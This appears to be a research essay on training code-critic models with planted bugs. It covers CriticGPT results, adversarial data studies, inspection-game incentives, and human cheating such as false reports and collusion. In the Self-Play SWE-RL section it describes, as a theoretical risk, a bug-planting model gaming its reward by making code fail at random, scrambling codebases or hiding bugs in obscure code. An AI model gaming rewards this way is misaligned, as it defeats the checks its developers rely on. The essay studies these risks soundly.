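McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on programs in which a rater had already noticed a natural bug. Contractors compared its critiques with human-written ones without knowing the source of either. They preferred CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time, counting ties as half. The published range of 60.5% to 65.1% is a 69% confidence interval. A 95% interval, which is more usual, would be about 58% to 67%, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's at almost the same rate, 62.7%.

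Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. The models' lead was smaller on natural bugs, where human critics were stronger competition because people are better at finding bugs that another person has already caught. The smaller lead therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models were worse at finding natural bugs.

Contractors' preferences also reflect more than the number of bugs found. People who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people who worked alone, and contractors preferred these joint critiques 60.4% of the time. But CriticGPT invented problems and made trivial complaints much more often than people did.

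Some of CriticGPT's success came from a search that OpenAI added after training. For each program, the search generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one based on its reward model score and the number of passages it commented on. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was because CriticGPT had received less training than ChatGPT and had become more cautious, making fewer comments but getting a larger share of them right.

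### How much the tampered code contributed

To control for the difference in training, the researchers trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its ordinary data, with about as much training as CriticGPT. Even without the search, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs than this version did, and more of its comments were right. It also did better on planted bugs. OpenAI's critique data was therefore more useful for training a code critic than ordinary ChatGPT data.

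That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the planted bugs from the effect of the other critique data. CriticGPT had learned from thousands of judgments about which critiques were better, while the other model had learned mainly from judgments about answers. Practice at critiquing might have given CriticGPT an advantage even if nobody had planted any bugs.

A second experiment tested this question more directly. The researchers trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code, and these critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. However, GPT-4 did all the grading, using the contractors' scheme, and the researchers did not follow up with human ratings.

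Leaving out the tampered code also removed the reference descriptions. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the missing descriptions were the real problem, because raters agree less about critiques without them, which makes the reward model less accurate. The critics may also have had less data to learn from, since most of the collection was tampered code. If the missing descriptions explain the result, easy planted bugs or natural bugs with good descriptions might have worked nearly as well.

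Not everything CriticGPT learned from planted bugs carried over to natural ones. Compared with ChatGPT, the version without the search gained more on planted bugs than on natural ones. CriticGPT also tends to leave out errors that contractors seldom planted, which is a predictable result of the training. If only 1 in 200 programs in a collection mishandles time zones, a comment about time zones will rarely match a reference description, and raters will often mark it down as trivial or invented. The critic then learns to stop making such comments, even if time zones cause far more trouble in ordinary answers.

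### Errors that nobody had caught

A critic is most useful for errors that people miss, but somebody had already found the natural bugs in these tests. Two other experiments by McAleese and colleagues included errors that nobody had found.

In one review, CriticGPT checked ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. Contractors confirmed a substantial problem in 24% of the answers it flagged. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of all the answers they rated again.

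McAleese and colleagues don't report how often CriticGPT flagged an answer. If it flagged 10% of the time, it exposed substantial problems in only 2.4% of all answers (24% of 10%), fewer than the second raters found. It would have needed to flag 25% to reach 6%. A contractor who reads a confident criticism may also judge an answer more harshly than one who reads the answer alone.

Still, the critic found serious problems that raters had missed, mostly in answers without code, even though its training had centred on planted bugs in Python. The researchers did not run ChatGPT as a critic on the same answers, so training on planted bugs may not be why the critic found these problems.

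In the other experiment, contractors had to pick the correct one of two programming-contest solutions, and critiques from an early critic about the size of GPT-4 did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers had generated many solutions to find hard pairs, but the critic had only one attempt at each solution and no search. McAleese and colleagues suspect this imbalance explains the failure, but they did not test whether a critic with more attempts would have helped.

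### When questions written to fool a model hurt

Language researchers have tested the effect of such data more directly, because they can easily train the same model on two sets of questions and compare the results. For each of the two models in their randomized study, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions about each passage:

- questions that had fooled the model
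- a random sample of the questions written against the model, whether or not they had fooled it
- questions written without a model

They trained three models on each set and tested them on 12 existing collections of questions. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 after training on questions written without a model than after training on questions meant to fool BERT, and on six it did better by more than 10 percentage points. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT gave exactly the official answer 35.1% of the time after training on questions written without a model, but only 23.5% after training on those that had fooled it.

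The results for RoBERTa, a stronger model that no worker in this study had competed against, show where each kind of training helped. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the official one. SQuAD and NewsQA contain ordinary questions about encyclopedia and news articles. DROP's question writers could submit only questions that models got wrong. An earlier team collected the questions in the last column by having people compete against RoBERTa.

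| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | NewsQA | DROP | Written to fool RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | 60.0 | 33.8 | 34.1 | 21.9 |
| Random sample of those written against BERT | 65.4 | 39.5 | 38.1 | 21.3 |
| Written without a model | 66.4 | 44.0 | 24.4 | 12.8 |

Training on questions meant to fool one model helped with questions meant to fool another, but usually hurt performance on ordinary ones. One likely reason is that workers had learned to avoid topics the model handled well, which skewed the mix of questions.

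Training only on the questions that fooled the model gave worse results than training on the random sample in three of the table's four columns, and about the same in the last. It also did worse on most of the 12 collections. Some of the harm may have come from wrong answers, because questions that fool a model are more likely to be faulty and Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. Questions that fool a model also overrepresent whatever it is bad at. Either way, the result suggests that a critic project should train on some of the bugs its critic caught as well as those it missed.

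Mixing in other data reduced the harm. When the researchers added 23,100 questions from an existing collection to each training set, the sets written against a model matched the ordinary one on more of the 12 collections. OpenAI also mixed some unmodified code into CriticGPT's training data but did not report how the amount affected the results.

### When they helped

Kaushik and colleagues' workers competed against a model that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the model learns from the workers' examples over many rounds. Workers read one of ten paragraphs and wrote statements that either followed from it or didn't. One group worked without a model, another against a fixed model, and a third against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements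 per round for 20 rounds.

A worker earned a bonus when a statement fooled the model and other workers confirmed its label. Three people checked each statement without seeing the label. If they disagreed, two more checked it, and the researchers kept the statement only if four of the five agreed. They kept all confirmed statements, including those that hadn't fooled the model.

For the test, Wallace and colleagues, with five other researchers, wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs without trying them on a model. They dropped 21 that most people could not label reliably. After each of the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate. Its progress then levelled off, and by the end the model trained on statements from the changing contest was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors, which implies about 79% accuracy for the model trained on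 ordinary statements. People averaged 93.2%.

The statements from the changing contest were also longer and more varied, and their labels were harder to guess without reading the paragraph. Each cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary statement, but ordinary statements had largely stopped improving the model, so buying more of those would not have closed the gap.

Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Wallace and colleagues checked every label, kept unsuccessful attempts and replaced the model each round, so a worker could not rely on the same weakness for long. They also tested on new statements about the ten paragraphs used in training, while Kaushik and colleagues tested on unfamiliar collections. When Wallace and colleagues tried two unfamiliar collections, the models trained on each of the three kinds of statements did about equally well, and no better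 than the model they had all started from.

That last result matters because critics constantly review new programs. Wallace and colleagues' final model learned from about 700 statements on each paragraph, and no project will plant 700 bugs in each program. The gains may depend on covering a small area thoroughly. OpenAI updated its contractors' critic only twice, so its data collection may also have resembled the early rounds, when ordinary statements worked better.

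### What newer studies add

Planted errors can include nearly every mistake a model makes and still fail to teach the model to recognise its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. They replaced some correct steps in worked solutions with artificial errors, then trained the models to flag the mistake and give the correct step. They based the artificial multiplication errors on real ones. When they took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial versions for each error, the exact natural error appeared among them at least 95% of the time.

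In Sudoku, one trained model recognised 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of natural ones. In multiplication, another recognised 83% of artificial errors and 20% of natural ones. The most successful model recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40% of them.

The likely reason is that a natural error occurs where the model finds the wrong step convincing, while an artificial error can appear anywhere. A critic that reviews another model's work should have less trouble with this, since the two may find different mistakes convincing. But CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI studied started from the same partly trained model, so they may have found the same mistakes convincing. The experiment also used much smaller models than these and tasks simpler than code review, and nobody chose the errors to evade detection.

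Two other studies support training on errors that nobody intended. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had coding agents add features to software and collected the bugs the agents introduced by accident. Models trained to repair 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. The difference is small, and it concerns repairing bugs rather than finding them. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) reports that a critic trained on one model's real answers also detected errors in other models' answers about tables. It raises the possibility that training on synthetic errors taught a model the peculiarities of those errors rather than how to detect errors in general.

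Other recent work tests critics on both kinds of bug without training them on either. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs made by language models (5.6%), but only 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). A program made the mutants by changing one operator at a time, so they provide little evidence about bugs that people try to hide. Six other supposed natural bugs were correct code that failed its tests because of simulator quirks. Before Mahmud removed them, they accounted for half of all the missed bugs.

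*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The researchers scored code reviewers from 0 to 1, combining the share of bugs found with the share of comments that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real bug fixes. But the changes with planted bugs had a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 for the real fixes, and the researchers counted every passage that a real fix had altered as the location of a bug. The same model scored 0.364 on a different set of real changes, for which people had selected the comments a good reviewer should make. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from the longer changes and the crude labelling of real bugs.

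Natural bugs may also depend on code that the critic can't see. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz reported that it worked much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the changed lines. CriticGPT trained on short, self-contained programs, so it got no practice tracing a mistake from one file to another.

Planted bugs can look natural. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts could not reliably tell bugs planted by a language model from natural ones. A collection of such bugs could still have the wrong mix of errors for training a critic.

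### The experiment that is missing

To find out what the evasion condition contributes, a project would have to change the condition and keep everything else the same. It could randomly assign contractors to three groups, all of whom would plant bugs in the same ChatGPT answers, write reference descriptions and earn the same hourly pay:

| Group | Sees a critic's comments on the bug | When the project accepts a bug |
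|---|---|---|
| No critic | No | The bug is real |
| Critic for information | Yes | The bug is real |
| Evasion required | Yes | The bug is real and the critic misses it |

Comparing the first and second groups would show whether feedback alone improves the bugs, and comparing the second and third would show what the requirement adds. A fourth group could receive a cash bonus for each missed bug. Checkers who don't know which group a bug came from would decide whether it is real, to keep fakes from passing as subtle bugs.

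The project would then train critics on equal numbers of bugs from each group, starting from the same model and using the same method to rank critiques. It would also train a critic on a random sample of all real bugs from the group that had to evade the critic, including those the project had turned down. This would separate the effect of trying to fool the critic from the effect of keeping only the successes, as Kaushik and colleagues did with questions. Bugs that evade detection may take longer to write, so the project should also compare collections that cost the same.

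The experiment would need a sample of natural errors that isn't limited to those someone had already noticed. To find them, researchers would run tests on a random sample of answers and have experts spend several hours on those that tests can't check. Every critic should make the same number of comments, because one that makes more will catch more bugs by chance.

The test set would also have to be large. Suppose one critic catches 60% of natural bugs and another catches 65%. If both review the same bugs and their results differ on 20% of them, the project needs about 625 bugs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The project should train several critics for each group, since two training runs on the same data can give different results.

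An overall catch rate could still obscure the main benefit. In an invented example, 80 of 100 natural bugs are common and 20 are hard to see. A critic trained without an evasion condition catches 75% of the common bugs and 20% of the hard ones, or 64 in total. A critic trained with one catches 68% and 45%, or about 63. If a human reviewer has already found 80% of the common bugs and 10% of the hard ones, 16 common and 18 hard bugs remain. At the same catch rates, the first critic would find about 16 of these and the second about 19, so the second would be more useful to that reviewer even though it finds slightly fewer bugs on its own.

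## How do inserters and catchers adapt to each other, and how can they cheat?

When catchers read more carefully, inserters plant fewer subtle bugs because they no longer make money from them. Catchers, in turn, don't earn more by reading carefully if the bugs are obvious. A bonus for one side therefore changes what the other side does. Workers on both sides can also collect bonuses without doing the work, for example by reporting bugs that don't exist or by sharing answers.

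### A game with one bug per item

The figures in this illustrative game are invented. Every item contains one bug, and the inserter decides whether it is obvious or subtle. A subtle bug costs the inserter $4 more in time and earns a $10 bonus if the catcher misses it. The catcher either skims the item, which reveals only an obvious bug, or reads it deeply, which costs $10 in effort and reveals any bug. The catcher earns $20 for catching the bug. Neither worker knows what the other has chosen.

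| | Catcher reads deeply | Catcher skims |
|---|---|---|
| **Obvious bug** | Inserter $0, catcher $10 | Inserter $0, catcher $20 |
| **Subtle bug** | Inserter −$4, catcher $10 | Inserter $6, catcher $0 |

No pair of fixed strategies is stable. If inserters always planted subtle bugs, catchers would read deeply, and inserters would do better with obvious bugs. Catchers would then start skimming, and subtle bugs would work better again. The stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side varies its choices in proportions that leave the other nothing to gain by changing.

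Let *c* be the extra cost of a subtle bug, *B* the bonus for a miss, *k* the cost of deep reading and *R* the reward for a catch. If catchers read a share *q* of items deeply, a subtle bug earns *B*(1 − *q*) − *c* on average and an obvious bug earns nothing. Both kinds of bug earn the same when *q* = 1 − *c*/*B*. If a share *s* of bugs are subtle, deep reading earns *R* − *k* and skimming earns *R*(1 − *s*). Both ways of reading earn the same when *s* = *k*/*R*. With the figures above, catchers read 60% of items deeply and 50% of bugs are subtle.

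Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs and rewards. Raising the reward for a catch from $20 to $40 cuts the share of subtle bugs from 50% to 25% and leaves deep reading at 60%. Raising the inserter's evasion bonus from $10 to $20 increases deep reading from 60% to 80% but leaves the share of subtle bugs at 50%, so in this game a project would not get more subtle bugs by offering a bigger bonus.

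A high reward for catching also wastes money if the aim is to collect subtle bugs. Raising the reward from $20 to $40 a catch increases the average bonuses paid to the two workers from $18 to $37 per item, and from $36 to $148 per subtle bug. Lowering it to $12.50 would increase the share of subtle bugs to 80%. But below $10, deep reading is never worthwhile for catchers, so they would skim everything and miss every subtle bug.

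A model acting as the catcher doesn't choose how hard to work in this way. In OpenAI's 2024 project, the inserters could adapt to the critic continuously, but the critic changed only when OpenAI updated it.

### Do people play this way?

Workers can reach the equilibrium only if they respond to what the other side earns, and they may not know that. They are more likely to respond to their own pay and to what happened last time.

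Economists and sociologists have tested this in laboratory versions of the game, called inspection games. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played 30 rounds in groups that changed each time. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could spend 5 points to inspect someone and earn 10 if that person had stolen. A thief gained 5 points per theft and, if caught, lost 6 points in some rounds and 25 in others. In equilibrium, people would steal 50% of the time under either punishment, and the harsher punishment would only reduce inspections, from 83% to 20%.

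Inspections fell under the harsher punishment, but by less than predicted, and thefts fell too. The thief is like an inserter who plants a subtle bug, so the result suggests that inserters would respond to their own bonus after all. A bigger bonus for inserters would probably lead them to plant subtle bugs somewhat more often, and lead catchers to read more carefully. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern, apparently from the same participants, and adds that people learned only slowly. If a project changes its bonuses every few weeks, its workers may never settle into stable behavior.

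*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) is the closest test of raising the catcher's reward. Among 200 participants, higher rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which the theory does not predict. By analogy, paying catchers more would make them read more carefully and lead inserters to plant fewer subtle bugs.

Another experiment compared fines and bonuses for the person under inspection. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) notes that in theory fines deter bad behaviour, but bonuses for good behaviour can encourage bad behaviour if the inspecting party pays them, because inspection then costs more and becomes rarer. Fines did deter bad behaviour in the experiment. *Inducing Good Behaviour*, a research briefing by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that bonuses did not make workers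 try harder, and that workers and employers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses. But workers earned less with fines than without them. A project that fined its contractors might lose some of them, which could easily outweigh the benefit.

### Reporting bugs that don't exist

A catcher who knows that every item contains a bug can submit guesses even after finding nothing. If a catch pays $20 and a false report costs nothing, a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth $1 on average. Ten different guesses about the same bug, each with a 5% chance, are worth $10, as much as a deep reading earns after its cost.

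Charging for false reports makes guessing less attractive. If a correct report earns *R* and a false one costs *L*, reporting pays on average only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(*R* + *L*). With a $20 reward and a $5 charge, catchers profit on average only from reports they are more than 20% sure of. A $20 charge raises this threshold to 50%.

How strict to be depends on how much work a false report creates for the people who check it. McAleese and colleagues faced this choice with CriticGPT, whose search they could adjust to produce longer or shorter critiques. They did not know which balance between missed bugs and false claims would help raters most, and they considered it too expensive to find out by collecting a separate set of training data with the critic at each setting.

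Programming contests show how many wrong reports a project may have to handle. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three contests in which teams of builders wrote software to a specification and teams of breakers looked for defects in it. The builders did not plant bugs. To report an ordinary bug, a breaker had to submit a test that a reference program passed and the builder's program failed. In the first contest, the automatic check rejected 15,314 of 24,796 reports, or 62%. Many were probably honest mistakes, but the scoring rules did not deduct points for rejected reports. The rejection rates in the later contests were 33% and 45%. By then the organisers had halved the number of ordinary bugs a team could report in each program, but they had also set different programming problems, so the lower limit may not explain the improvement.

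A project also needs clean items (items with no bug), so that "nothing is wrong" can be the right answer. Any bug reported in a clean item is a false report, so false reports are easy to count. The items must actually be clean, though, and OpenAI's experience with answers rated flawless shows that one rater's approval is not enough to ensure this.

Clean items in the inspection game make deep reading pay less often, because they contain no bugs to find. Inserters can therefore use subtle bugs more often. If 20% of items are clean, the equilibrium share of subtle bugs rises from 50% to 62.5%. The project could restore it to 50% by raising the payment for a catch from $20 to $25, or by keeping it at $20 and charging catchers $5 whenever they call a flawed item clean. Paying catchers for correctly calling an item clean would not help, because someone who skimmed the item and saw nothing would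 earn that payment too.

### Working only on the items that pay

Suppose catchers review a mix of ordinary answers and answers with planted bugs. Only the planted bugs come with a reference description, so catching them is the easiest thing to pay a bonus for. A catcher who learns to recognise which answers have planted bugs can work hard on those and approve the rest with little checking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse a similar problem, in which a worker checks the output of an AI tool and the employer can't see how carefully. When the tool is rarely wrong, a worker paid only for correct finished work earns almost as much by accepting everything as by checking carefully. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, the least an employer can pay to sustain a given level of effort grows in proportion to 1/*p*,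 where *p* is the tool's error rate. A fall in errors from one in 10 to one in 1,000 would multiply that minimum by 100. More elaborate rules based on accuracy can slow this growth, but the minimum pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

The proposed solution is to mix in sentinel tasks, in which the employer deliberately shows the worker a wrong output and pays a bonus for correcting it. In the paper's simplest example, a worker who puts in effort *e* catches a wrong output with probability *e*, and the effort reduces the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. If a share *ρ* of tasks are sentinels with a bonus of *b*, the worker gains *ρbe* − *e*²/2 on average, which is highest when *e* = *ρb*. With 20% sentinels and a bonus of 4 in the model's units, the worker catches 80% of errors. This incentive does not depend on the tool's own error rate, so it stays the same however good the tool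 becomes.

A worker who can partly recognise sentinels will put more effort into items that seem more likely to be sentinels. Yin and colleagues point out that effort on ordinary items disappears only if workers can identify sentinels perfectly, but it can fall a long way before that. In ordinary items that seem to have only a 2% chance of being sentinels, the worker in the example catches 8% of the errors instead of 80%.

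The researchers also simulated workers who underestimated the chance that an ordinary item was a sentinel by 20%. Estimates based on these workers' labels were somewhat less precise, but still better than those from the methods without sentinels. The simulated workers followed the formula exactly, so the result can't show how quickly real catchers would learn to tell sentinels from ordinary items.

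Past AI errors that people later corrected are the hardest sentinels to recognise because they are genuine. But a project needs a supply of them and can't produce more on demand. Planted errors are easier to produce, but workers may learn what they look like. Yin and colleagues argue that this matters less when errors are much harder to find than to fix, since the worker still has to read the whole item.

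That argument holds for an ordinary slip, such as the missing `+ 1`, but it fails for many trick errors. A catcher who has seen one look-alike Cyrillic letter can write a short script to search for others and collect every such bonus without reading a program. In a mixed collection, catchers can therefore also use trick errors to tell which items they can ignore.

### Sharing answers and splitting the bonus

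In the inspection game, an inserter's bonuses only just cover the extra work of planting subtle bugs, while a catcher is left with $10 per item on average. Both can earn more if they agree in advance that the inserter will plant an obvious bug and the catcher will skim the item, collect $20, and give the inserter $5. Each is then $5 better off, but the project has paid for a worthless bug.

If the project accepts only subtle bugs, the inserter can plant one and tell the catcher where it is. That leaves $16 to share after the inserter's extra $4 of work, and the catcher appears unusually skilled. If the bonus for a miss were $30 instead of $10, the pair would earn more by agreeing that the catcher will report nothing. Colluders choose whichever outcome pays more in total, and the catcher also avoids the effort of reading.

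Paying the inserter according to the catcher's effort lets the two collude in a different way. The inserter plants an obvious bug and tells the catcher where it is, and the catcher waits until 95% of the time has passed before reporting it. Under the earlier rule of $10 times the effort, the inserter receives $9.50 for a bug that would earn $0.90 on average without collusion. *Fool Me Twice* had some protection against this, because the voter lost every point that the writer gained from a slow answer. A project that pays the two sides separately loses that protection unless it reduces the catcher's reward as time passes.

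Whether collusion is worth the risk depends on the chance of discovery and the value of future work. A pair that gains $10 per item by colluding will lose money on average if the project detects 5% of their shared items and detection costs the two more than $200 in combined future earnings. The project can make agreements harder to reach by keeping workers anonymous and matching them at random. It can also compare pairs, and should investigate if a catcher finds nearly all of one inserter's bugs but only 40% of everyone else's.

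Build It, Break It, Fix It relied mainly on its scoring to discourage collusion. Builders lost points for each distinct defect that breakers found, and breakers gained them. An ordinary bug was worth 25 points, a crash that broke memory safety 50, and a security failure 100. If several breaker teams found the same defect, they split its points equally, and a team that reported one defect several times scored for it only once. The contest also limited how many bugs each team could report in each program, initially to ten ordinary ones and later to five. These rules gave breakers a reason to examine many programs and look for defects that others would miss.

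Parker and colleagues consider three kinds of collusion:

- **Two teams of breakers share a bug.** They would have to divide its points.
- **A builder helps a breaker.** The builder loses what the breaker gains, so neither should want to help the other.
- **Two builders share code or advice.** The organisers looked for copied code and could disqualify the teams. They had no clear way to detect private advice, but considered it a minor threat.

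The argument about breakers holds only if nobody else has found the bug. Suppose three other teams have already reported a security failure worth 100 points. A fourth team that reports it would get 25 points. If that team shares the bug with a friend, all five finders get 20 points each, so the two friends have 40 points between them instead of 25, and the other three teams lose 5 points each.

The rule also depended on someone recognising that two reports described the same defect. The contest left this to the builders, who could recover points by submitting one fix that resolved several reports. In the first contest, 375 fixes resolved 2,252 reports, and the organisers confirmed most fixes in a minute or two each. But many builders didn't submit fixes. Fixes covered only 23% of the accepted reports in that contest and 38% and 45% in the next two, so many duplicates probably kept their full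 value. Offering prizes to lower-ranked teams as well in the third contest did not increase the number of teams fixing bugs. A project that pays for unique bugs should have its own checkers compare the reports.

Builders and breakers had opposite interests in points, but a builder with no chance of a prize had little to lose by pointing out weak spots to a friend who was a breaker. It is unknown whether anyone did this. Inserters would find it easier to tip off a catcher, because they know exactly where the bug is.

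In the third contest, breakers also used a quirk in the rules to present some ordinary bugs as security failures, which were worth four times as much. The organisers noticed only after the contest, and reclassified the bugs for their analysis. Without the loophole, teams might have spent more time on real security problems. A bug project that pays more for severe bugs should expect inserters and catchers to argue for the higher category in the same way, and should have someone else decide the category.

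### Inserters who judge their own bugs

OpenAI's contractors tended to overrate their own critiques when comparing critiques of code they had altered, although McAleese and colleagues report that the contractors occasionally found a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive. The contractors weren't told who had written each critique, but they presumably recognised their own.

When OpenAI tested its critics, it did not let contractors rate critiques they had written. The training comparisons had no such rule, so the reward model may have learned to favour the contractors' way of writing. The effect on CriticGPT is unclear, because a contractor can overrate their own critique and still rank the three model-written ones correctly.

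An evasion bonus would give inserters a financial reason to judge catchers' reports unfairly. Suppose an inserter plants 100 bugs, and catchers identify 50 clearly, describe 20 vaguely and miss 30. At $10 for each miss, the inserter should receive $300 if the vague descriptions count as catches, but could claim $500 by rejecting them. An inserter could also write a narrow reference description of a bug, so that a catcher who explains it differently seems to have missed it.

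The project can prevent much of this by collecting the description before any catcher sees the item, and by having someone with no stake in the bonus decide whether a report matches it. Raters agree fairly well on that question, so one independent rater may be enough for most reports. The inserter, who knows the bug best, can still explain why a report is wrong, as long as someone else decides.

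## Can models replace the paid inserters?

Models can already do part of the job. They can plant large numbers of errors when a program can check the results, and a mathematics critic trained against such a model became better at judging ordinary solutions. There is less evidence that models plant more natural errors than people do, or that they can plant the errors their critics most need to learn to catch.

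### A model that plants errors for a critic

McAleese and colleagues found that their contractors' bugs were very different from ChatGPT's own, so they suggested training models to insert subtle problems that resemble models' usual errors. They left this to future work.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, tried something close to this in mathematics, training two copies of a small language model, one as an inserter and one as a critic. The inserter first learned from PRM800K, a collection of solutions with labelled steps. It trained on pairs of correct and incorrect steps that followed the same beginning, so it practised turning correct steps into incorrect ones that had actually occurred.

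The two models then competed. The inserter altered one step of a correct solution, and the model that wrote the solution finished it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The researchers accepted the alteration as an error only if that model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The inserter scored +1 if the researchers accepted the error and the critic missed it, and −1 otherwise. The critic saw both altered and correct steps and scored +1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one.

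After two rounds, the critic's average score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of steps labelled by people, had risen from 70.8% to 77.7%. Scores on two other benchmarks also rose, but mostly because the critic raised fewer false alarms:

| Benchmark | Errors caught, before → after | Correct steps accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 74.2% → 76.9% | 67.8% → 74.8% |
| DeltaBench | 64.0% → 52.8% | 45.9% → 68.2% |

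On DeltaBench, which contains long solutions from reasoning models, the critic ended up missing more errors than before.

The inserter and critic also had to be fairly evenly matched. After one round, the inserter fooled the new critic with only 13.2% of its errors, and further training on that pairing lowered the ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. When the researchers instead paired the new inserter with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time, the score rose to 77.7%. A project that keeps updating its critic should therefore check that its inserters can still fool the latest version.

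Chen and colleagues' results don't show what evasion contributed, because they didn't train a critic on errors that weren't designed to evade detection. They also didn't measure whether the inserter's errors stayed natural as it learned to fool the critic.

### How Self-Play SWE-RL breaks software

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to repair them. This is only indirect evidence about critics, because the model repairs code that is already known to be broken and has tests that the repair must pass, while a critic has to find and explain a bug without tests or prior knowledge that one exists.

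The inserter receives a project's code but no instructions for testing it, so it must first work out how to run the tests. It then plants a bug by deleting files or sections of code, or by undoing earlier changes found in the project's history, such as bug fixes. It also adjusts the remaining code so that the project still runs, and removes or weakens some of the tests that would expose the bug. The solver later sees these test changes in reverse, as a specification of what the code should do.

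Seven automatic checks decide whether the bug is acceptable:

1. The listed test files exist in the original project and include every test file that the inserter weakened.
2. The inserter's program for reading test results reliably reports which tests passed and failed.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes at least a minimum number of files.
5. Enough of the tests that passed before now fail.
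6. Weakening the tests makes some of the failing ones pass.
7. Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass.

The fifth check excludes equivalent changes, and the seventh excludes irrelevant edits. The seventh can also reject real bugs, because if two files each break the same test, restoring one of them leaves the test failing.

### What the inserter earns

The solver typically attempts each bug eight times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the inserter's reward is:

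- −1 if the bug fails a check
- −0.8 if *s* is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

| Successful repairs out of eight | Inserter's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | −0.35 |
| 8 | −0.80 |

The reward, like the effort rule for paid inserters, favours hard but solvable bugs. It is highest when the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, but an inserter can't guarantee exactly one success. If the solver has a 5% chance of repairing a bug on each attempt, it will usually fail all eight, and the average reward is about −0.28. The average reward peaks when the solver's chance of success is about 26%, close to the roughly 20% that Wei and colleagues give.

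This carefully designed reward made almost no difference, as the solver learned nearly as well when the researchers rewarded the inserter only for passing the checks. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the inserter too little information about what makes a bug hard. OpenAI's contractors had more information because they could read the critic's comments.

The inserter's instructions mattered more. When simply asked for bugs, the inserter tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. Deleting code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of earlier changes worked best. The reversals may help because they bring back mistakes people really made.

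When a bug is made by deleting code, the solver mostly has to rebuild what is missing, which is unlike most debugging. The researchers also keep the faulty code from failed repairs and give it to the solver as new bugs. These bugs resemble the ones developers create by accident, and they change as the solver changes. The researchers do this for only one round because bugs from later rounds would be more likely to overlap with existing ones.

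The trained model's solve rate was 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, two collections of real software issues. It stayed ahead of a model trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected.

Wei and colleagues also explain how a cleverer inserter could cheat. It could make the program fail at random, at whatever rate maximizes its reward, then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the cause. It could also keep hiding one type of bug under increasingly obscure code. The researchers doubt that rules alone can prevent such trick errors. They recommend using many real projects and stopping the training before the inserter drifts far from its original instructions. They present the cheating as a theoretical risk, not as something their model did.

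### Valid bugs that are too hard to learn from

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a model to repair planted bugs. Its checks require that the original project runs and passes the target tests, that the edit planting the bug applies and stays within set limits, and that the target tests then fail while the other designated tests still pass.

In an early trial without help from another model, the student (the model learning to repair) attempted 63 planted bugs four times each. It never repaired 47 of them, always repaired three, and had mixed results on 13. The training method compares successful and failed attempts at the same bug, so the student could not learn from the other 50. A second model, the teacher, repaired 17 of the 47 at least once. Neither model repaired the remaining 30, although undoing the edit that planted the bug would have fixed each one.

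Liang and colleagues therefore reward the inserter for bugs that the student can learn from. A bug counts if the student always fails but a teacher succeeds in at least two of four attempts, so that the student can study the teacher's repairs. It also counts if the student sometimes succeeds but a teacher succeeds more often. The inserter loses 1 point for an edit that stops the project from running or does catastrophic damage, and 0.4 points for other invalid edits. It loses nothing for an acceptable edit that doesn't break the target tests.

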